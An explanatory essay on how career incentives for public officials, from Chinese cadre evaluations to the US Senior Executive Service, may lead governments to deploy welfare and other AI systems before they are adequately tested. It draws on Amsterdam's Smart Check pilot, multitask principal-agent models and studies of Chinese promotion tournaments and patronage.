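# Career incentives of public officials and the pace of risky technology deployment

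## What officials decide about AI, and how their careers are judged

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer citizens' questions, sort paperwork, watch streets and pick out benefit claims for checking. Public officials decide when these systems go into use and how much testing comes first. The people who control officials' careers (party superiors, ministers, agency heads and voters) judge them partly by what they launch. If they favour early launches, governments may put risky systems into use too soon. In the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of mostly rich democracies covering 2023 and 2024, 35 of 36 member countries reported using AI in at least one area of government, but only 14 required a risk assessment before launch.

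Suppose a city official runs a project that uses AI to give welfare applications risk scores, and investigators look into the applications with high scores. The system has done well on old cases. The official can launch it in June, or wait until December and spend the six months running it alongside caseworkers without acting on its scores. Launching in June would bring any savings sooner and give the city's leaders something to announce. Waiting would give the official a chance to find a fault, such as a tendency to wrongly flag one group of residents, before it delays anyone's payments.

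Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a screening model that the city's welfare department began designing in 2019. In May 2022, the first version wrongly flagged applicants of non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those of Western nationality. After the team reweighted its training cases, internal tests showed similar results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and a 20% gain in accuracy over caseworkers. These results would have seemed to justify a full launch, but the city ran a limited pilot on live applications, with a caseworker also reviewing each one. Across nearly 1,600 applications, the model was now biased against women and people of Dutch nationality.

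The journalists found that the model also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at picking the right ones. The city, however, reported on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to beat the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists and the city agree that after five months of live use the city still could not rule out discrimination, although tests on old cases had seemed to rule it out.

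### Four powers over deployment

Officials influence which AI systems go into use, and when, in four ways. The most obvious is buying. In March 2025 the city of Xiamen in southeast China published a list of 110 AI uses that its city and district departments wanted, with contact details for each. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the list's covering notice into English as *Notice of the Xiamen City Data Administration*. Officials also subsidise AI. According to the OECD, one Danish fund put about €26 million into 40 public-sector AI projects.

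Officials make licensing decisions when private firms run the system. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless taxi rides in San Francisco at all hours. Finally, officials can direct their own staff to use a system. In the mildest form, a central agency urges other agencies to use it. *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) reports on an August 2026 memo of this kind from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. A firmer form is an adoption target, a performance goal based on how fast or how widely people take up a technology. The United Arab Emirates has set such a target.

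The official responsible for the benefits system may hold two of these powers, since the same person can sign the contract and tell caseworkers to follow the scores.

### Three career systems

In China, the Communist Party decides which officials are promoted. Its cadre evaluation system scores them against targets, and the scores are used in appointments. The governing rules, *党政领导干部考核工作条例* (regulations on assessing leading Party and government officials), took effect in April 2019. Assessors look at political and moral character, ability, diligence, results and integrity, and each year they give the official one of four grades. As a rule, no more than 25% of officials can receive the top grade. Those who receive it three years in a row are preferred over equally qualified candidates for a post. Officials given the second-lowest grade receive a formal warning, and that year does not count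 towards the service they need for promotion. Those given the lowest grade are demoted by one rank. Superiors once judged officials largely on economic growth, and China Policy's *practising a correct view of political performance* dates the broadening of the criteria from 2012. The 2019 regulations require assessors to weigh hidden achievements as well as visible ones, and to give more weight to workplace safety, social stability and new debt. Researchers disagree about how far these scores, rather than loyalty and connections, decide promotions.

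Permanent civil servants in Western states normally keep their jobs when the government changes, and they advance through appraisal by superiors. In the United States, whose system other countries do not necessarily share, the Senior Executive Service had 6,647 members as of April 2026, most of them career staff. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026) sets out its rules. Executives are rated on a five-level scale, and their bonuses, typically 5% to 20% of basic pay, depend on the rating. An executive who receives two unsatisfactory ratings within five years must leave the service, but usually moves to a lower government post.

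The Trump administration tightened this system in 2025. At least a quarter of each rating now depends on "faithful administration of the law and the President's policies", which OPM called the "most critical element" of the review, according to Federal News Network's *SES members' adherence to President's policies to become 'most critical element'* (2025). In agencies with five or more executives, no more than 30% can receive the top two ratings unless the President waives the limit. OPM justified the limit in *Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (2025) on the grounds that most executives had been getting those ratings. The cap is close to the Chinese one, and under both, one official's good rating can come at another's expense.

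Elected leaders answer to voters, and between elections to councils, parliaments and the press. Political appointees answer to whoever appointed them, and those in the American executive service can be removed at any time. In February 2025 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies to open the post of chief information officer, who runs an agency's computer systems, to political appointees wherever it was still reserved for career staff.

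Paul de Koning, who managed Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, wanted perhaps 12 more months to test and refine the system. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped it in November 2023. He later told the council that continuing would have been hard to justify: "There would have been parties who would have rightly criticized me about that." The model does not score most of the people whose opinions matter to an elected government. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, people who do not receive benefits systematically overestimate how far recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers pay them to guess accurately. A politician who listens to the average voter may therefore underestimate how worried claimants are.

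### The argument

A career incentive is the effect an official expects a decision to have on their promotion, reappointment, reputation or later employment. Risky deployment means putting a system into real use when its chance of causing serious harm is untested or known to be high.

1. Officials expect their careers to depend on how others judge them.
2. Those who judge them see and reward speed and launches more than safety.
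3. Harm from haste rarely reaches the official in time to affect the career.
4. Officials have enough discretion to change what goes into use and when.

Therefore governments deploy systems sooner, and with less testing, than they would if officials bore the full consequences of their decisions.

The first premise is hard to deny for China and the United States. It requires only that officials believe their ratings matter, and career rules in both countries tie pay, rank or dismissal to those ratings.

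The premise about what superiors and voters reward is much more open to dispute, but China's leaders assert something close to it. From late February to July 2026 the Party ran a campaign to correct officials' ideas of good performance. *Recalibrating officials' understanding of governance achievement* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, named vanity projects and hidden risks among the results of the wrong ideas. Xinhua also reported that Xi Jinping, the Party leader, had already criticised local governments for chasing fashionable industries such as chip-making regardless of local conditions. In *Improving the Performance Evaluation System*, the Chinese theorist Chen Jiaxi explains that some officials prefer projects their superiors will see, while replacing underground pipes or controlling pollution attracts little attention and assessors lack a sound way of recognising such work.

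These passages are good evidence of what the Party's leadership thinks lower officials do wrong. They are weaker evidence of how often it happens, because the leadership has reason to blame local officials for habits that its own targets encouraged, and none of the passages concerns untested AI. The written rules also discourage these habits by requiring credit for hidden achievements. Instructions from the top remain mixed. When the campaign ended, Xi called for appointments to put practical work first and to favor officials who "dare to take responsibility, show initiative", according to China Daily's *Impact of Party-wide campaign lauded* (2026). An ambitious mayor could read that as a reason to launch in June.

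The evidence from American law is weaker. Congress listed six criteria for appraising senior executives, including cost efficiency and timeliness. Safety is not a separate criterion, so an executive whose extra testing prevented a harm would have to claim credit for it under "quality of work".

Chen Jiaxi writes of projects that look outstanding at the time but leave debts, abandoned sites and environmental damage after the official has moved on. In the same August 2026 instruction, Xi asked for more action against newly appointed officials who neglect problems their predecessors left, which suggests that officials often leave before they have to face the problems themselves. One large exception is the Netherlands, where the tax and benefits authorities, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. The whole government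 resigned over it in 2021, two years after the algorithm became public knowledge.

Officials' discretion over AI varies more than the premise suggests. Amsterdam's council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, which suggests that the department had wide discretion until then. The alderman could end the project by announcing a decision, which the council later endorsed. British ministers have used the same freedom. Booth (2025), in *Welfare system AI pilots dropped over 'false starts'*, found that they had shut down or dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system. In the 22 OECD countries in the survey that do not require a risk assessment before launch, officials can skip one unless another rule prevents it. Budgets, suppliers and courts still limit all these officials, and an official directly ordered to launch by June has no choice that career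 incentives could influence.

### What the argument does not claim

This argument differs from a charge of corruption, though people often confuse the two. A corrupt official takes a bribe from the vendor or buys from a relative, while the official who launches in June takes nothing, breaks no rule and may sincerely think the system is ready. Detectives and auditors can deal with corruption, but they would find nothing to act on in the second case. Some conduct is borderline, such as the sham project launches and inflated statistics that Xinhua describes, where an official deceives superiors to advance a career rather than for money.

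The career-incentives claim also resembles the claim that governments rush because rival states do. In European AI Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*, Likhita Banerji of Amnesty Tech, Amnesty International's technology programme, gives this reason for governments deploying welfare AI without proper testing: "No government wants to get left behind in the great AI race." A government could act like that even if all its officials cared only for the national interest. But if career incentives matter, two officials in the same country who face the same foreign rivals should choose different launch dates when only one is up for promotion that year. Rivalry also explains less when a system screens benefit claims in one city, where no other state gains from a delay. The two causes can reinforce each other, because a national leadership that has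 decided it is in a race will look for speed in its subordinates.

An early launch does not prove that anything has gone wrong. The OECD counts failure to adopt AI as a risk, and waiting also harms people. In Amsterdam, more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, and the caseworkers had their own biases, against women and Dutch nationals. The city went back to relying on those caseworkers after the alderman stopped the pilot.

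A rough calculation shows how career incentives could lead an official to launch too early. Amsterdam projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year, so a six-month delay would cost about €1.2 million. Suppose that a serious fault would do €10 million of damage (an invented figure) and that six more months of testing would be sure to catch it. An official who bore all the consequences would launch in June if the chance of such a fault were below 12% (1.2 divided by 10). But if the official got full credit for the savings and had only a one-in-five chance of still being in the post when the fault came to light, they would count the damage as only €2 million and prefer June at any chance up to 60%. Between 12% and 60%, the official would launch in June even though the city would do better to wait.

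If the chance of a fault is below 12%, June is the right month whatever the official's motives. Officials can also be biased toward waiting. One who gets all of the blame for a fault but credit for only a tenth of the savings would wait whenever the chance of a fault exceeded 1.2%, costing the city €1.2 million each time.

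## Why rewarding speed can reduce effort on safety

In the June-or-December example, the official leaned towards June although nobody had offered a bonus for an early launch. Economists attribute this to career concerns, meaning that people put effort into whatever shapes others' opinion of their ability because that opinion decides their next job.

### Working for a reputation

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999), which dates from 1982, models a manager on a fixed wage whose results are the sum of talent, effort and luck. Neither the manager nor employers know how talented the manager is, so employers estimate talent from the results and set the next wage to match. This gives the manager a reason to work harder, because employers could mistake some of the improvement for talent. Employers expect this and subtract the effort they think a manager in that position will make, so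 the effort does not mislead them. The manager must still make that effort, since anyone who works less than employers expect looks less able than they are. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the paper without changing its conclusions.

*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) derives a simple formula for the strength of this motive. The reward for a little more effort is d × V/(V + N), where d is the weight the manager puts on the future, V is the variance of talent and N is the variance of luck. People therefore work harder when their results are a better measure of their talent. If d is 0.9 and the variance of luck equals that of talent, the reward is 0.45. If the variance of luck is only a ninth of that of talent, the reward is 0.81.

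The same reasoning applies to an official judged on both speed and safety. Everyone can see whether a system went live in June, but the harm that a round of testing prevented is much harder to see. A superior who judges one underlying ability from both results should weight each in inverse proportion to its noise variance. If the safety record has 16 times the noise variance of the launch record, an hour spent on speed does 16 times as much for the official's reputation as an equally productive hour spent on safety. A superior who values safety highly can therefore still reward speed.

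Governments rely on career concerns more than firms do. Tirole (1993) pointed out in *The Internal Organization of Government* that agencies have many goals, some of which cannot be measured reliably, and often have no rival to compare them with. Bonuses therefore work poorly, which leaves promotion, re-election and later jobs to motivate officials. He drew four conditions from Holmstrom's model for career concerns to be effective. The people who control an official's career must see the performance, the performance must be informative about future ability, the official must care enough about the future, and showing ability must not be too burdensome for the official. A launch date easily meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if superiors think that launching on time is a sign of talent.

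Career concerns can also make managers too cautious, as in Holmstrom's investment examples. A failed project lowers everyone's estimate of the manager's talent, while proposing no project leaves it unchanged. In one version, even a manager with no dislike of risk turns down projects that the firm would want. Officials hurry when their superiors see launches but not failures, and wait when their superiors mainly notice failures.

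Tirole also showed how neglect of a task can sustain itself. Suppose results equal talent multiplied by effort. An official who makes no effort on a task then gets the same result whatever their talent, so superiors learn nothing about talent from the result and stop looking at it, and the official has no reason to start trying. The opposite pattern, in which superiors pay attention and officials make an effort, is just as stable. Tirole's example is a defence programme officer whose superiors judge talent by whether programmes start and keep going. The officer has little reason to watch costs, so the superiors have little reason to judge the officer on them. Safety testing could be neglected in the same way. The Chinese rules that require assessors to credit hidden achievements may have little effect in a department where hardly anyone works on such achievements.

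Giving an agency several missions makes this worse. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) applies the theory to government agencies and finds that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, especially when outsiders cannot tell which mission an agency is pursuing. In *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2022), Tirole summed this up as "grasp all, lose all". He also warned that an agency given a new mission without new resources may neglect its core work, especially if the politicians who influence its leaders' careers care most about the new mission. A benefits office told to adopt AI with its existing staff faces this risk.

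### The multitasking model

Career concerns explain why officials might care more about speed than safety, but not why a stronger reward for speed should reduce effort on safety. That argument comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studies workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of its examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

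A two-task version is enough here. Let s be the effort an official puts into speed, such as chasing approvals and pressing the supplier, and t the effort put into safety, such as running the system alongside caseworkers and checking whether it wrongly flags one group. Let a be what the official's career gains from each unit of s, and b the gain from each unit of t. Neither has to be money. The effort costs the official

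½(s² + t²) + g·s·t

The first part means that each extra unit of work on a task is harder than the last. The second part describes how the tasks affect each other through g, which lies between −1 and 1. If g is positive, work on one task makes work on the other harder, because both use the same staff and time.

The official chooses s and t to make a·s + b·t, minus the cost, as large as possible. That means adding effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

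a = s + g·t

b = t + g·s

The second equation gives t = b − g·s. Putting this into the first gives a = s + g·b − g²·s, and so

s = (a − g·b)/(1 − g²)

The same steps for the other task give

t = (b − g·a)/(1 − g²)

Effort cannot be negative, so when b is below g·a the official does no safety work, and s equals a. Because g·a is subtracted, a higher reward for speed lowers safety effort when the tasks compete, even if the reward for safety stays the same.

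With g = 0.5, the numbers are:

| Reward for speed (a) | Reward for safety (b) | Speed effort (s) | Safety effort (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.47 | 0.07 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Raising the reward for speed by half cuts safety effort by more than 80%, even though total effort rises from 1.2 to 1.53. A superior who looked only at total effort would be pleased. Safety effort falls because testing becomes more burdensome as the official puts more effort into speed (s). The first hour of testing brings the official a reward of 0.8. Its burden is 0.4 when s is 0.8 but 0.73 when s is 1.47, which leaves almost nothing to gain.

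The last row shows that raising the reward for safety from 0.8 to 1.05 brings safety effort back to 0.4. Lowering the reward for speed to 1 again would also restore it. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that an employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it.

The reward for speed can rise even if no one announces a bonus for launches. American senior executives' ratings depend partly on carrying out the President's policies, so their reward for speed rises if those policies call for faster adoption of AI.

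### Equal rewards, or weak ones

In the table, g is one half, so safety effort disappears when b falls to half of a. In general, the official works on both tasks only if the smaller reward is more than g times the larger one. The more the tasks compete, the closer the rewards must be for the official to work on both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom focused on the extreme case, where g is 1 and only total attention matters. An hour of work is then equally burdensome on either task, so the official spends all the hours on the task with the greater reward. The official will divide the time only if a and b are equal. Course material from the University of Michigan calls this the equal compensation principle.

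If nobody can measure safety work, it can't be rewarded, so b is zero. Keeping the rewards equal then means not rewarding speed either. A fixed salary still produces some speed and some safety, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a reward and divide it as their employer asks. Adding a reward for speed produces more speed but no safety.

They used this to explain an oddity in building contracts. Contracts for home renovation rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. They argue that a commercial buyer can specify and check the quality of standardised work, while a homeowner cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail and would lose them by paying for speed. They admit another plausible reason, that homeowners keep changing the design.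 The parallel with AI is fairly close, though. Paying for speed is reasonable when the buyer can check what is delivered, but much less so for a welfare model whose faults may show only in live use, as Amsterdam's did.

With g = 0.5 the advice is less stark. This example assumes that nobody can measure safety work, that the official's 0.8 comes entirely from personal concern for claimants, and that a unit of either kind of effort is worth 1 to the city. The city's gains plus the official's satisfaction, minus the cost of the effort, total 0.46 when the reward for speed is 1.5 and 0.96 when it is 1. The total peaks at 1.13 when the reward is 0.5, half of what speed is worth to the city, and is only slightly lower, at 1.12, with no reward for speed. If the tasks did not compete, the best reward would be 1.

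The evidence that employers behave this way comes mostly from private firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of fast-food chains, where people who buy a franchise keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Strong rewards for current sales do not tempt franchisees to run down the business, because they own its long-term value, but they might tempt a hired manager to do so. This fits the theory, but it is direct evidence only of how owners write contracts, not of how officials treat safety.

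Governments could instead try to raise b by making safety measurable. But Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that after China set ceilings on accidental deaths that officials could be denied promotion for exceeding, reported deaths bunched suspiciously just below the ceilings. Governments could also use rules instead of rewards, such as a ban on launching untested systems. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid restrictions of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

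### How far the assumptions hold

Everything above depends on g being positive, but g can be negative when good testing speeds up delivery by catching faults while they are still easy to fix. With g = −0.5 and the original rewards of 1 and 0.8, speed effort is 1.87 and safety effort is 1.73. Raising the reward for speed to 1.5 increases safety effort to 2.07, because an official who wants to deliver faster has more reason to test. In their model of teachers, Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise find that the case for rewarding the measurable task is stronger when the two tasks help each other.

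In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, however, only the official's own costs count. A safe system is more valuable to the public when it arrives early, but that makes no difference unless safety work also makes the official's job of launching it easier. Tests on old cases probably do this, since they are quick and prevent embarrassing rework, but a pilot that has to monitor live applications for months almost certainly does not. The sign of g may therefore change during a project, and the tasks compete most near the end, when the launch date is close and the remaining tests are slow. This is a judgement about how projects run, as Holmstrom and Milgrom did not try to measure g for public officials.

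Many officials care about the public, and the model counts this concern as part of a and b. An official who values speed and safety exactly as the city does, with each worth 1, puts 0.67 into each task without any career reward. Adding a career reward of 0.5 for speed doubles speed effort to 1.33 and halves safety effort to 0.33, although the official cares about safety as much as before. Concern for the public raises effort at the outset, but a reward for speed alone still reduces effort on safety. This concern is therefore most useful where superiors do not add one-sided rewards.

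Zhang's *Contest in Multitasking* (2023) suggests that adding tasks to officials' assessments can work better than the simple model implies. Chinese counties once competed mainly on economic output, but by 2021, 62.5% of the provinces in Zhang's list scored them on a wider set of indicators, with more weight on the environment. Zhang argues that leaders who could not win on growth can now compete on other indicators, and that the extra competition raises effort on both the old and new tasks. Provinces changed their scoring at different times, so Zhang could compare those that had changed with those that had not, and the results supported the argument.

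If this is right, adding safety to an official's scorecard need not reduce delivery. But provinces could score the new tasks in Zhang's study, so the finding does not help with safety work that assessors cannot see. Leaders in this theory also specialise in what they are relatively good at, so a county that is relatively good at fast launches might still neglect testing while the average across counties improved.

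Employers can also give the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom found it best to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards and a lighter load. In a city, one official could promote a system and another evaluate it, so that a strong reward for launching would no longer draw the evaluator away from testing. The evaluator's career would also depend on testing well, and in Dewatripont and colleagues' work on agencies, this kind of specialisation strengthens officials' incentives.

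Holmstrom and Milgrom's model lets the employer divide work however it likes, but they acknowledge that speed and quality often cannot be separated, because a worker can always hurry and pay less attention to detail. A developer rushing to meet a June date will leave more faults for the tester to find. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, found that the case for narrow jobs weakens as tasks become closer substitutes, which is the reverse of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result, and that it weakens further when workers have moral standards of their own.

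Separate staff will sometimes disagree, and somebody has to decide. In his 2022 paper, Tirole gives the example of a prime minister who settles disputes between the economy ministry and a spending ministry. In the city, the mayor would decide. If the tester wants to wait until December but the mayor faces an election in the autumn, the system may still go live in June.

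## Promotion tournaments among Chinese officials

Chinese mayors do not face contested elections, but they compete with the leaders of other cities in their province for the same few higher posts. Economists call this a promotion tournament, in which superiors compare officials of equal rank and promote the best performer. The reward for speed then depends on outperforming rivals, which can encourage riskier choices than the steady rewards in the multitasking model.

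Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen set out the theory for firms in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). Two workers compete for the higher of two wages, which the employer pays to whoever produces more. Each worker's output is the sum of effort, private luck and luck that both share, such as a good year for the industry. The employer sees only output. An extra unit of effort is worth the wage gap multiplied by the increase in the worker's chance of winning. For evenly matched workers whose private luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that increase is about 0.28. If the standard deviation doubles, it falls to 0.14, and the employer has to double the wage gap to get the same effort.

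Luck that affects both workers' output equally does not change who wins a tournament, which makes tournaments attractive to a ruler who cannot observe effort. Suppose a slump abroad cuts growth by two points in every province. A ruler who promotes only governors with growth above 8% will pass over hard-working ones because of bad luck, but ranking the governors against one another will give the same order as before the slump.

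The ranking is fair only if the provinces are alike. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024) describes the argument that they are alike enough. Since the 1980s, provincial leaders have had wide powers over their regional economies, so the central government can compare provinces. Comparison was much harder in the Soviet Union, where each national ministry ran an industry.

### When a gamble beats a sound policy

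Only the winner of a promotion tournament is rewarded, so a policy with worse average results can still give an official a better chance of promotion. Suppose a mayor needs a score of 1.5 to be promoted, and scores are normally distributed. A sound policy has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a riskier policy has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The sound policy reaches 1.5 in 6.7% of cases. The riskier policy reaches it in 15.9% of cases, because 1.5 is only one standard deviation above its mean.

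| Score needed for promotion | Chance with the sound policy | Chance with the risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40.1% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 22.7% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 10.6% |

The gamble improves a mayor's chance of promotion when the required score is above 0.5, which 31% of mayors with the sound policy would reach. Higher posts are usually open to a smaller share of officials. In *Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014) found an average promotion rate of 7% among provincial leaders.

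The risky policy also ends below −2 in 22.7% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the sound one. This doesn't hurt the mayor's chances of promotion as long as superiors treat a disaster like any other failure to win. If every mayor chooses the risky policy, the winning score goes up, nobody's chances improve, and the cities end up half a point worse off on average.

Blocking the promotion of officials whose policies caused serious harm would help, but it would have to stop many of them. Suppose the score measures only what superiors can see when they decide, such as a successful launch, so that a harmful launch can still win. If the bar is 1.5 and the sound policy never does serious harm, the gamble remains the better bet until superiors discover the harm and block promotion for 58% of the gamblers who would otherwise have won.

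### How superiors set targets and score them

Below the central leadership, China has 31 provinces, then prefecture-level cities, counties and townships. At each level, a Party secretary shares leadership with a government head, such as a governor or mayor, and normally ranks higher. Since 1984, the Party committee at each level has managed the careers of leaders one level down. Before that, it also managed those two levels down. County leaders therefore compete mainly for the approval of their city's Party committee.

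Growth targets tend to rise as they pass down from the national government to provinces and cities. Kefan Chen (2025), in *Growth at the Margin*, reports that provincial targets often exceed the national one by 10–30%, and that city targets typically add another two or three percentage points. A national target of 8% could thus become 9% for a province and 11% or 12% for a city. Officials at the different levels first negotiate the targets for months. The targets are not legally binding, and they have become less ambitious since 2013.

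Lower levels of government turn targets into points. In 2017 Laiwu, a district of the city of Jinan, scored township leaders out of 1,000 points across 38 categories, according to Su and Tao. Building projects and attracting investment carried 100 points each and government revenue 80, while Party-building carried 23% of the points. The weights differ from place to place. In 2006 the city of Wenzhou scored its counties out of 100, with 52 points for economic results, including nine for output and its growth, and 48 for political and social results, including seven for social stability.

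Researchers call the countable, heavily weighted goals hard targets and the vaguer or lighter ones soft targets. A veto target outranks both, because failing it blocks promotion regardless of the official's other results. Laiwu's veto targets covered workplace safety, food safety, pollution and deaths in fires, and failing one disqualified a leader from that year's assessment. None of the veto targets Su and Tao list concerns digital systems.

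Points are only part of the yearly grade. In Yueyang, a city in Hunan province, assessors gather a county's other leaders, its department heads and the leaders of its townships to grade the county's Party secretary on all five official criteria, only one of which is results. Central rules require assessors to hand out a fact sheet of the leader's achievements beforehand. A popular launch would look good on that sheet, but a secretary who drove the staff too hard to achieve it might lose votes.

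These grades do little to distinguish officials from one another. In 2021 Gansu province put 98.9% of its 2,038 leading officials in the top two of the four grades, so the threat of demotion for the worst performers applied to almost nobody. Su and Tao also note that the Party handles assessment and promotion under separate rules, with no formal link between them. Officials with three top grades in a row get preference only over otherwise equal candidates.

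An official's chance of promotion depends partly on age. In *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?*, Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023) counted city Party secretaries as real competitors only if they were 57 or younger and had been in post for at least two years, because the others had little chance in the next round. Officials close to the age limit need to rise quickly, and Pang and colleagues mention bribery as one way to do so. Younger officials have time to build a record, which is cheaper and safer than bribery and remains useful later.

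Superiors also rotate leaders between posts. To pick the ablest mayor, a superior has to separate what a leader contributes from what the city would have achieved anyway. *Subnational Leaders and Economic Growth* (Yao and Zhang, 2014) used these moves to do the same with more data than a superior has. A leader who does well in two very different cities probably deserves some of the credit, and the paper concluded that leaders matter for local growth.

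### Does growth win promotion?

Early studies looked at provincial leaders. Bo (1996) found that from 1949 to 1994, strong growth protected these leaders from demotion but made promotion less likely. That period included Mao's rule, when putting the economy ahead of ideology was dangerous, so later researchers mostly started their data in the late 1970s.

Maskin, Qian and Xu (2000) ranked provinces by economic growth and by Central Committee seats per head at the Party congresses of 1977 and 1987. Provinces that rose in the growth ranking tended to rise in the seat ranking too. Su and Tao explain that this is thin evidence about careers, because the study followed provinces, while the Party promotes individuals, and it had few controls for other differences between provinces. Counting seats per head is also odd, because provinces get roughly equal numbers of seats whatever their population,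 much as American states do in the Senate.

Li and Zhou made the tournament famous with a 2005 paper. They followed provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and classed each outcome as the end of a career, a move at the same level, or a promotion. Faster economic growth, whether in the latest year or on average over a leader's time in office, substantially raised the chance of a better outcome. The effect remained when they worked with Chen to extend the data to 2002 and compare leaders with their neighbours and immediate predecessors. By January 2022 the 2005 paper had 2,964 citations in English and 5,887 in Chinese.

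In 2010, Tao and colleagues rechecked the data, corrected some errors, and could not reproduce the finding. They also found no significant effect for 1979 to 2002. Pang and colleagues tabulate ten tests covering several levels of government. Three found that growth or revenue significantly helped officials' promotion, two found this effect only in counties, and five did not find it.

Some of the positive results may also reflect what officials report more than what they do. In *The Limits of Meritocracy*, Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016) found that mayors' own figures on One Child Policy enforcement predicted their promotion, but an unmanipulated measure did not. They concluded that the government wanted to promote good performers but underestimated how unreliable its information was. If so, a mayor who reports a successful AI launch may get credit whether or not the system works.

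### Connections

The main rival explanation is patronage, in which senior leaders promote people tied to them. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) studied how members of the Central Committee ranked from 1982 to 2007. In the committee chosen in 2002, members with ties to Deng Xiaoping through birthplace, college or work ranked 14 percentile points above the average, although Deng had died five years earlier. Members tied to the incoming leader, Hu Jintao, had a seven-point advantage, and those tied to the outgoing leader, Jiang Zemin, had none. Economic growth in officials' provinces made no significant difference to their rank.

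Connections do not always help. Fisman and colleagues (2020) found that ties to members of the Politburo, the Party's top council of about two dozen people, lowered a Central Committee member's chance of joining it by 5 to 9 percentage points. They controlled for birthplace and college to separate the effect of ties from, for example, the quality of Tsinghua University's graduates. Francois, Trebbi and Xiao (2023) found that belonging to a faction raised the chance of promotion by 10%. They measured faction membership instead of personal ties, and their data started later than those of Fisman and colleagues, which included Mao's years.

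Jia and colleagues argued that connections and performance reinforce each other in promotions. They studied provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009 and counted a leader as connected if they had worked in the same branch of the Party or government, at the same time, as a member of the small committee that decides promotions. A one-standard-deviation rise in growth increased a connected leader's chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more than an unconnected leader's, a large difference given the average chance of 7%. Weak performers rarely advanced, whatever their connections. Ties to senior politicians who did not decide promotions showed no such pattern.

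Jia and colleagues argue that a top leader can safely promote an able junior who is loyal, but that an able outsider might become a rival. The combined effect was stronger when the junior was much younger than the patron, which fits this explanation. Su and Tao object that other researchers have been unable to reproduce the combined effect.

Bramoullé and Huremović (2026), in *Promotion through Connections*, reanalysed the same data to find out why connections help. If superiors learn something extra about a candidate through a connection, good or bad, their decisions about connected candidates should look more random to an outsider who lacks that information. If connections only bring favours, superiors should hold connected candidates to a lower standard. Bramoullé and Huremović found evidence of the lower standard and no sign of extra information.

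A lower promotion bar for connected leaders could by itself make growth seem to matter more for them. Because promotion is so rare, most unconnected leaders are too far below the bar for a good year to change the decision, while connected leaders are close enough that it can. Whether or not growth actually counts for more in their evaluations, connected officials would have the stronger reason to produce impressive results.

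Su and Tao studied the promotion of provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020. An able person may both attract patrons and run a province well, so it is hard to tell what earned the promotion. They therefore compared the same leaders before and after a change at the top gave them a patron or took one away. Leaders who had worked closely with one of the four core leaders (Deng, Jiang, Hu and Xi Jinping) had a large advantage. Economic growth did not improve a leader's chances in any period, whether the economy was booming or slowing.

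This is good evidence about patronage and somewhat weaker evidence about growth. Comparing leaders with themselves removes whatever is constant about them, including lasting talent, so the test might detect little effect of growth even if superiors used growth to judge talent over a whole career, as in Holmstrom's model. Su and Tao also doubt, on theoretical grounds, that an autocrat would run an honest tournament. Following published scores would mean giving up control over appointments, and rivals will try hardest to win over the most able subordinates.

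A patronage system can still produce hasty launches, because an official who depends on one patron has good reason to launch whatever that patron has publicly championed, and perhaps less reason to report faults.

### Counties, cities and Wiebe's replications

Economic growth probably matters more for promotion at lower levels of government. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) applied the same test to county, city and provincial leaders for 1999 to 2007. Growth in output and revenue helped county leaders win promotion but made no significant difference for city or provincial leaders. Pang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: junior leaders still have to prove their competence, while loyalty matters more in choosing top leaders.

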